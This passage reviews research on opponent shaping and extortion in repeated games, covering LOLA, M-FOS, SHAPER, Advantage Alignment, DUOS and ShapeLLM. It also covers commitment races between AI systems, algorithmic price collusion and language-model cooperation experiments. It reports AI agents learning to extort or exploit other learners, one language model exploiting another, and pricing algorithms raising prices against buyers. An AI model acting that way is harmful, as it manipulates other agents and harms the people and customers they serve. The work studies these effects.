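The extorter earns three points above the payoff for mutual defection for every point the opponent earns above it. The table gives one strategy that achieves this. Its third column shows the extorter's last move, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

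| Last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, which is the relation the extorter wants.

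Since the two payoffs rise together, the opponent earns most for itself by earning even more for the extorter. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so

X = (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73 and Y = (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91.

A learner that cares only about its own payoff will accept this, because constant defection would give it a payoff of only 1. With an extortion factor of 1, the two payoffs are equal, and the strategy can be tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

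Extortion works only against an opponent that gives in. An opponent that refuses loses 0.91 per round compared with its best reply, but the extorter loses 2.73, so if the extorter is also learning, refusal might teach it to demand less. If two players both stick to extortion with a factor of 3, their two equations both hold only if each player gets 1.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer players. Extorting programs earned more than generous ones if the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

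### Learning to shape over many updates

LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next learning step. M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead treats shaping as a separate game in which each move is a whole episode of the underlying game. The shaper chooses a policy for the next episode, the agents play, and the opponent updates by its own rule. A general-purpose training algorithm searches for the way of choosing policies that gives the shaper the highest total reward over 100 such episodes. The shaper needs no formula for the opponent's learning because it learns by trial and error how the opponent responds. It still needs some information: the opponent's current policy in simple games like the prisoner's dilemma, but only what happened in past episodes in the Coin Game.

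The table gives Lu and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperates, then switches back and forth between an extortionate policy and always defecting. The learner adjusts too slowly to keep up and scores less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best response to it. Against this opponent, M-FOS learned something close to a Press–Dyson strategy and averaged −0.71, which would correspond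 to an extortion factor of about 3 if the opponent always cooperated.

M-FOS's result against LOLA depended on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported its better score. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, both agents got close to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

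To get M-FOS agents to cooperate with each other, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up playing roughly tit-for-tat.

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how it plays. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) combined the two in a single network called SHAPER, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next. This memory can hold both what the opponent just did, which strategies like tit-for-tat require, and how the opponent has changed over many updates.

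SHAPER's effect on its opponent varied widely between games. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a series of moves around a grid, SHAPER averaged 22.4 per episode and its naive opponent 21.5. Agents in the naive baselines got between 5.6 and 7.0. In the Coin Game, SHAPER averaged 4.63 while its opponent lost 3.35. In both games, SHAPER was trained to maximize its own total payoff. Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game a poor test of shaping because simple strategies can succeed in it. A method with almost no memory scored 5.44 in that game.

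### Methods that need less information

LOLA requires an agent to know its opponent's learning rule. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Advantage Alignment, which instead assumes that the opponent tries to maximise its own payoff and is more likely to take actions that it expects to have high payoffs. An agent can then shape the opponent by changing which of the opponent's actions have high payoffs.

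The method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is for an agent than what it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's current advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the opponent's current advantage, β measures how strongly the opponent favours better-paying actions, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose βγ is 0.3, and a helpful action has an advantage of −0.4 for the agent and 1 for the opponent. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the formula gives −0.4 + 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and the agent helps more often. If they add up to −2, it gives −1, and the agent helps less often. The agent learns to help when the interaction has gone well for it and to withhold help when it has gone badly.

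In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced policies close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, under a technical condition on how the opponent's policy is written. Advantage Alignment does not simulate the opponent's next update, but it still needs the opponent's rewards to estimate A₂.

The formula extends to more than two agents by adding up the terms for all the others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated economy in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. With the simulator's default settings, even very strong incentives to care about the climate hardly changed the outcome. After the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective, the simulation became a social dilemma, and agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached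 the highest total wealth. This shows that the method can work with several agents, but the researchers had to adjust the economy to create the kind of problem the method is meant to solve.

A newer method, DUOS, also works without the opponent's rewards. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to act as the agent's learning rule. After every 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves, and outputs a change to the agent's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome. Training uses information about opponents, but the finished rule needs none beyond their moves.

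When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both agents at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives the naive learner about 0.6 per round, although it could have received at least 1 by always defecting. To check that DUOS was shaping its opponent, Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's policy after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the 92.9% rate must have depended on DUOS continuing to change its policy.

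Two DUOS agents, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds. DUOS also earned the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. But in the Coin Game, it learned to update almost exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner and did not shape other agents. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of update rule they allowed in that game was too limited. They left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because it failed their reproduction check, which is a reason for some caution about its published results.

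### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's learning through its moves alone. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. In each round, each agent read a description of the game and replied with a single token for its action. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a small set of weights added to the model.

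The ShapeLLM method organises training into trials. Each trial runs five games in parallel, and the agents play five episodes of 20 rounds in each game. The shaper's opponent is a naive learner that updates after every episode to raise its payoff per episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all the episodes. It therefore has a reason to accept early losses if they lead the opponent to play in ways that benefit the shaper later. The shaper's prompt includes the last round's moves and a count of every outcome so far in the trial, while the opponent's includes only the last round's moves.

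After training, each pair played 100 games. The table compares the average payoffs per round with those of two naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| "Cooperative" prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

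In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The shaper earned 3.96, but no extortion strategy could have earned it more than 3.67 against an opponent that replied as well as possible, because such an opponent would get at least 1. The actual opponent had learned to cooperate with an agent that almost always defected, possibly because it had stopped trying anything else. In a related test, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that models that initially chose one action almost every time sometimes never explored the other until the researchers added a reward for exploring.

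The exploitation did not depend much on how often the opponent initially cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's final payoff was at least 3.95 whether that rate was about 75%, 50% or 25%. Presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt reduced the shaper's payoff to 3.50.

To test whether the shaper's fuller prompt explained its success, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This made no real difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. But the naive learners in this test kept their usual settings, while the shaper's learning rate had been a tenth of its opponent's in the prisoner's dilemma and about 2.4 times as high in matching pennies. Some of the shaper's advantage may therefore have come from learning at a different speed. Each shaper also played only the opponent it had trained with, so it is unclear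 whether it could shape a new one.

In the stag hunt, shaping benefited both sides. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for hares gets 1 if the other does too and 3 if the other doesn't. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while a naive learner paired with a shaper consistently settled on the stag. Both agents get the most when they hunt the stag together, so the shaper has no reason to exploit its opponent.

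The "cooperative" prisoner's dilemma raises the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaves the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper now prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, but the opponent can still gain in any one round by defecting. The shaper nonetheless taught it to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but this led to an equilibrium where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. With the summed payoffs, the shaper does best by cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it has no reason to punish defection, whereas with the 6-point payoff it still prefers to defect against a defector. Changing an agent's goals to favour the common good can therefore fail if it also removes the agent's reason to retaliate.

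### From mutual extortion to cooperation

ShapeLLM and M-FOS both need one agent to update often and the other to plan over many of those updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that ordinary training can produce cooperation without these separate roles if agents meet enough different opponents.

Their agents are small recurrent networks that play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents score 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other scores −1. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating. The agent doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to work this out from the opponent's moves. Agents trained this way learned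 to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms the researchers tried. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game and uses its predictions to choose better actions.

To explain this result, Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during an episode and shift towards the best response without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it makes the agent behave like a naive learner that updates within a single episode.

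The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by behaving so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unequal terms. Under A2C, the extorter received a reward of about 1.25 per round, more than it would have received from mutual cooperation. Under predictive policy improvement, it received only about 0.9, still more than the frozen agent did.

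Finally, two extorters played each other. The equations for Press and Dyson's strategies showed that two extorters that never changed would end up defecting. But these agents adapted to each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation within an episode, and training then reinforced the change. The two agents trained by predictive policy improvement ended up cooperating. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

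Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the original set-up. Agents trained only against other learning agents ended up defecting. So did agents that met the full mixture of opponents but were told at the start of each episode which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. An agent told this does not need to infer anything from its opponent's moves. Its training in effect splits into two separate problems, and the part against other learners is much like training without the fixed strategies.

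These results fit the proposed explanation. So does the early training on the full mixture, where both sides began episodes by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more. But the results also fit a simpler explanation. Some of the random strategies reward cooperation and punish defection, much like tit-for-tat. An agent may learn from these strategies to repay cooperation, and then do the same with other learners because it can't at first tell them apart from the fixed strategies. Removing the fixed strategies or labelling the opponents would prevent this too. The staged experiments show that mutual extortion can turn into cooperation, but not how much of the cooperation in the full mixture came about that way.

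Weis and colleagues suggest that their method offers a scalable path to cooperation for large AI models, which already learn in context and train on diverse data. Their two-player experiments support this only in part. With two players, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the player it wants to influence. In a group that shares a resource, it would also hurt members who had cooperated, and they might respond by defecting. Each agent in the experiments also sees the other's moves perfectly, unlike the noisy observers discussed earlier.

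Larger models might also exploit the fixed length of the episodes, which these small networks did not. Every episode lasts exactly 100 rounds, which the researchers consider long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent could learn to defect in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's ten-round games, and its opponents might learn to defect earlier.

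In Weis and colleagues' experiments, knowing from a label what kind of opponent they faced led learning agents to defect. This raises a difficulty for deployed agents, which often know whom they are dealing with, and for the reputation systems that depend on this knowledge. Identification need not have the same effect in practice, because a name attached to a record of past behaviour gives an agent different information from a label that only identifies the opponent as a learner. But these experiments don't show that agents would keep cooperating if they could recognise each other.

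## Who gains and who loses in different kinds of game

When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another, the second model gained in the stag hunt and lost most of its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. This difference was largely due to the games' payoffs, whose effect is easy to calculate in simpler versions of such games. In each game below, one agent moves first, and an observer sees the move and then chooses its best response.

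### Four games with a visible first move

In this version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability p expects 4p from joining, and so joins only if p is at least 3/4. Two hunters who each put p at 1/2 both go for hares and get 3. If one of them visibly sets off after the stag, the observer's p rises to 1, so the observer follows and both get 4.

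A blurred view can spoil this. Suppose the observer sees the move correctly 90% of the time. If p starts at 0.5, seeing the other hunt the stag raises it to 0.9, and the observer joins. If p starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.69, so the observer goes for hares and the first mover gets 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the observer defects whatever move it sees, so the first mover defects too and both get 1. Both can do better if the observer sees a binding rule instead of a move. Suppose the first agent commits to cooperate if the observer does and to defect otherwise, and can wait to see what the observer does. The observer then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and both get 3.

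The first agent, which writes the rule, can also choose a less generous one. If it cooperates in return only 40% of the time, the observer still averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by cooperating, more than the 1 it gets by defecting. The first agent then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. This is similar to Press and Dyson's extortion, but in a single round.

In chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, they crash and get 0. When neither can see the other, the equilibrium that treats them alike has each going straight one time in three. They average 2.67 each and crash in one game out of nine. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, the observer swerves, because 2 is better than 0. The commitment raises the total from 5.33 to 6 by preventing a crash, but the observer gets 2 instead of an average of 2.67.

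In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Players who choose at random and in secret average 0. A player who has to move first in full view loses 1 every round, and so benefits from hiding the move. That player can safely reveal that they are tossing a fair coin, as long as they hide how it lands. If the opponent knew that the player showed heads 60% of the time, the player would lose 0.2 per round on average.

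| Game | Neither sees the other | First mover | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both doubtful at first | 3 each | 4 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visible act | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visible rule that always repays cooperation | 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 2.67 each | 4 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | 0 each | −1 | 1 |

### Commitment races

A driver who goes straight in chicken gets 4 only if the other driver finds out in time to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its options where the other side can see. A driver could throw the steering wheel out of the window, for example. But if both drivers know this trick, each wants to use it first.

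Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in races of this kind. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in itself when it faces a credible threat. It therefore wants to commit before the others do. Committing "before" another agent here means committing without having learned of its commitment, regardless of clock time.

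A small calculation shows how the race can hurt both sides. Before a game of chicken, let each agent either commit blindly to going straight or wait. An agent that waits swerves if it sees that the other has committed, and if both wait, they play the ordinary game and average 2.67. If the other agent commits with probability c, then

committing pays 4(1 − c), and waiting pays 2c + 2.67(1 − c).

The two are equal when c = 0.4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 40% of the time, so both commit and crash in 16% of games. Each averages 2.4, which is less than it would get if neither could commit.

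Commitments can clash even when both agents only mean to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about which demands are fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its best possible outcome. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, of which A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33 hours and B 67, about two-thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 117 hours, and each regards the other's demand as bullying.

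Kokotajlo argues that even a capable system may fail to avoid this problem, because an agent in a race falls behind while it thinks and so may commit before it knows enough to commit wisely. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but this is not very reassuring. Software can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain that the problem is big.

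An observer can make blind commitments unprofitable by giving in only some of the time. In chicken, an observer who considers 3 each to be fair can swerve for a committed opponent slightly less than three times in four. The opponent then averages slightly less than 3 and would have done better by agreeing to swerve. The same rule reduces the waste when agents disagree about what is fair. In the computing example, A could accept B's demand for 67 hours three times in four. B would then average 50 hours, the share that A considers fair, and A would average 25. A quarter of the hours would be wasted instead of all of them.

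This works only on opponents that take the observer's policy into account. An opponent that committed without considering that policy will still go straight, and the observer then averages 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by always swerving. The opponent may also have refused to compromise for the same reason as the observer, because an agent known to compromise loses bargaining power. Both sides can then lose, as with Abreu and Gul's stubborn bargainers.

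Another remedy is a waiting period between announcing a commitment and being bound by it, during which agents could withdraw commitments that clashed. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight could then back down. But each would prefer the other to do so, and the delay could start a new contest over who withdraws last.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist others' commitments by making its own before simulating those agents. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that its method would stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

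### When sellers cooperate and buyers pay

The payoffs so far cover only the two agents. If the agents are sellers, their cooperation can mean high prices for customers.

In the simplest model of price competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, two sellers offer the same product and every buyer chooses the cheaper one. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and buyers will pay up to 1 for it. A monopolist would charge 1. With two sellers, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls almost to 0.

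*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that one seller can prevent this without ever reacting to its rival. The rival sets its prices with a no-regret learning algorithm, while the first seller, called the "fixed seller", draws its price in every round from the same distribution. Random prices leave sales for both sellers, whereas if the fixed seller always charged 1, the learner would settle just below 1 and take every sale.

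Suppose the fixed seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. That profit is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The fixed seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

A better distribution raises prices much further. Let the fixed seller never charge less than 0.37, and let it charge at least p with probability 0.37/p for every p between 0.37 and 1. (It therefore charges the full 1 in 37% of rounds.) The learner now earns about

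p × 0.37/p = 0.37

at any price in this range. A tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the best of these, and the learner settles there. The fixed seller undercuts it 63% of the time, at an average price of 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same figures by computing the fixed seller's Stackelberg strategy for up to 200 possible prices.

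The learner also benefits, because ordinary competition would have left both sellers with almost no profit. If the learner's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm.

Buyers can lose even if the fixed seller does not find the best price distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the fixed seller earns at least as much as it would with uniformly random prices, both sellers get more than some fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely they can undercut each other. If the fixed seller earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns at least about that much. This lower bound is weak, at only 0.002 when c is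 0.125, but the computed prices are far higher.

A seller whose prices do react can raise its rival's prices with something like the visible rule in the prisoner's dilemma. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm whose software follows a lasting rule and responds to a rival's price before the rival can change it again. The rival cares only about its current profit, so it could not take part in ordinary collusion. As an example, suppose that production costs nothing and each seller's sales are

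2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

Two sellers each charge 1.56 if they set prices independently and 2.08 if they collude. If one seller's software instantly matches the other's price, p, the other seller sells 2.5 − 0.6p, so customers seem less sensitive to its price than they really are. That seller's revenue is highest at the collusive price, p = 2.08.

Brown and MacKay find that, compared with full collusion, a different rule can earn the algorithmic firm more and can leave buyers worse off. The rival does not have to understand the firm's rule. In their simulations, rivals that used a learning rule to set prices quickly reached the same outcome.

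### Does this count as collusion?

Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for firms that reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for cutting them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) quotes a definition of this kind by Joseph Harrington, as well as Ibrahim Abada and colleagues, who argue that high prices harm consumers whatever strategies produce them. The fixed seller does not collude under Harrington's definition, because prices that never react cannot punish anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to change, because prices in their equilibrium are close to the monopoly level even though neither seller makes threats and both maximise their profit.

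Hartline prefers to define competitive behaviour, and proposes to call a seller competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. A regulator cannot tell whether a seller commits to high prices on purpose or charges them out of ignorance, but it can estimate the seller's swap regret from market data without inspecting its code. In the example, the learner passes this test, but the fixed seller fails by a wide margin because it earns 0.37 per round against a rival charging almost 1, when it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the rival. The test can miss uncompetitive sellers if the regulator does not know their costs, because their high prices may look like competitive prices for sellers with higher costs.

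### When learning leads to high prices

The fixed seller raises prices because it does not learn from its rival. When both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms in the Bertrand model, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive. Bichler and colleagues prove a similar result that also covers sellers who see only their own profits. In their simulations of other algorithms, prices stayed high only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, which picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of its profit. This is probably because identical algorithms without randomness try the same prices at the same time, so they never collect data on the profit from undercutting each other. When at least one seller used a different algorithm, prices quickly became competitive. Prices might therefore be more likely to stay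 high when competitors use copies of one AI system than when they use a mixture of systems.

Some earlier research suggested that sellers could keep prices high by ignoring each other's prices when they estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two such sellers, using the demand formula from the price-matching example plus random noise. Some runs ended near the competitive price of 1.56, some near the collusive price of 2.08, and some in between. But a seller earns more by taking its rival's prices into account, so both sellers have a reason to do so. When both do, prices become competitive.

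High prices can also be the normal result of learning. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies firms that choose how much to produce (Cournot competition). Each firm has a belief about how the others respond to recent output, and plays close to a best response to that belief. It occasionally tests the belief against what the others did, and replaces it if the belief fails. It sometimes replaces a belief that passes, too, but less often the more it expects to earn. In the simplest version, the probability of replacing a belief that passes is ξ raised to the power of the firm's expected payoff, where ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01, a firm that expects a payoff of 1 replaces a passing belief 1% of the time, and a firm that expects 2 does so 0.01% of the time.

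The firm with the lowest payoff is the most likely to upset an equilibrium, so in the long run play settles on the equilibria where the lowest payoff is as high as possible. Wang and Wu prove that, with suitable settings for the learning rule, only collusive outcomes last if firms are patient enough, remember enough of the past and see each other's output accurately enough. The lowest profit among the firms is then higher than it would be under competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come close to the monopoly level, although none of them tries to maximise joint profit. A longer memory never reduces the lowest expected payoff among the firms, and may raise it.

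This conclusion depends on firms experimenting less when they earn more, which real pricing software may not do. It also describes the limit in which experiments become extremely rare, so play could take a very long time to reach the predicted outcome.

To see what such an outcome would mean for buyers, suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 1 minus their total output. The buyers' gain in the table is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

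| | Price | Each firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Full collusion | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For the firms, this is successful cooperation, since both earn more than they would by competing. But together they gain 0.028 while buyers lose 0.097, so the agents' cooperation leaves people as a whole worse off.

Firms might also choose algorithms that compete less fiercely. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) finds that a firm can profit from a slower algorithm, because cutting its own prices gradually gives its rival less reason to cut quickly.

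### Regulating what algorithms learn from each other

Courts have generally read US antitrust law as requiring an agreement between sellers, and neither the fixed seller nor the price-matching seller needs an agreement. The Justice Department maintains that existing law fully covers pricing software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The department recently reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which sells software that landlords use to set rents. Some states have passed new laws, but PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

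Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that recent measures in California and New York, which they read as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, target the wrong thing. Their main theorem is that in some games, a learner with no swap regret and any opponent from a broad class of learning algorithms cannot avoid creating patterns in their play that at least one of them can profit from. An algorithm must use such patterns to keep its swap regret low, so a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also rule out algorithms that pass Hartline's test of competitive behaviour.

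## Experiments with language models that see each other's past actions

A language model can read a record of what another agent did and respond to it without retraining. If language models behaved like the agents in the reputation models, they would also cooperate more when they knew that others could read about their actions. Several experiments in 2026 put language models in this position, and the results varied widely.

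### Public records and other ways to get cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games where cooperation benefits everyone but each player can gain by defecting. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot
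- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the one who names the lower number takes 2 points from the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected. The researchers then added mechanisms that might support cooperation. In some versions, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. They played either the same partner throughout or a new one each time. With new partners, a model saw what its partner had done to others. A fuller version of this record also included those other players' histories.

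In the remaining versions, players could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign a contract to pay each other depending on what they did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
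|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Same partner | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Records of strangers' behaviour helped a good deal in the trust game but hardly at all in the traveller's dilemma. They helped most in a stag hunt that the researchers added as a check, where they raised the average payoff from 3.7 to almost the maximum of 5. Nobody gains by betraying a partner in a stag hunt, so the models seem able to use records to coordinate, and seem to have trouble mainly when a player could gain by defecting.

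Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. The average then rose to at least 0.99 with a repeated partner, a mediator or a contract, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. This simulation method does not work with constantly changing partners, so it is unclear whether the average would also rise with records.

### Why theory allows cooperation in every case

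Under each mechanism, rational players can cooperate in equilibrium. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. A player that defects against a cooperating partner therefore gains 1 immediately. If its partners respond by defecting for the next three rounds, it loses 1 in each round that takes place, for an expected loss of

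0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1.95.

Three rounds of memory are enough to deter defection, and partners who have never met a defector can punish it after reading its record.

Strangers face an extra difficulty because punishing a defector looks like defection. Suppose Ann defects against Bob because Bob cheated Carol. A record of Ann's actions alone makes her look as bad as Bob, while a fuller record shows that she was punishing him. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players who see full histories can sustain cooperation using only punishments they would be willing to carry out. For simpler or shorter records, they prove a weaker result, in which players might not be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten.

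A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1. A contract can require each player to pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

Such contracts may have worked so well because a player under one does not have to predict anything about its partner. A player relying on public records has to expect that future strangers will read them and reward cooperation. If it expects everyone to defect regardless, its best response is to defect too.

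### Why a good record earned so little

When partners changed, models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

Tewolde and colleagues did not test what caused these results. They suggest that models handle long histories badly, which would fit the worse results with fuller records. They also suggest that a few defectors can undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. In their written reasoning, models with changing partners raised doubts about others' intentions in 58% of decisions. They never gave reciprocity as a reason, whereas some models with a fixed partner did.

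The comparison may also be misleading because a model meets partners without a history only in the first round. By the time it meets a partner that has just cooperated, it may have seen several defections, and it may have defected itself and so have less of a reputation to protect. Giving models a partner with an invented record of cooperation in the first round would show whether the record itself makes them less likely to cooperate.

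### Gossip about donors

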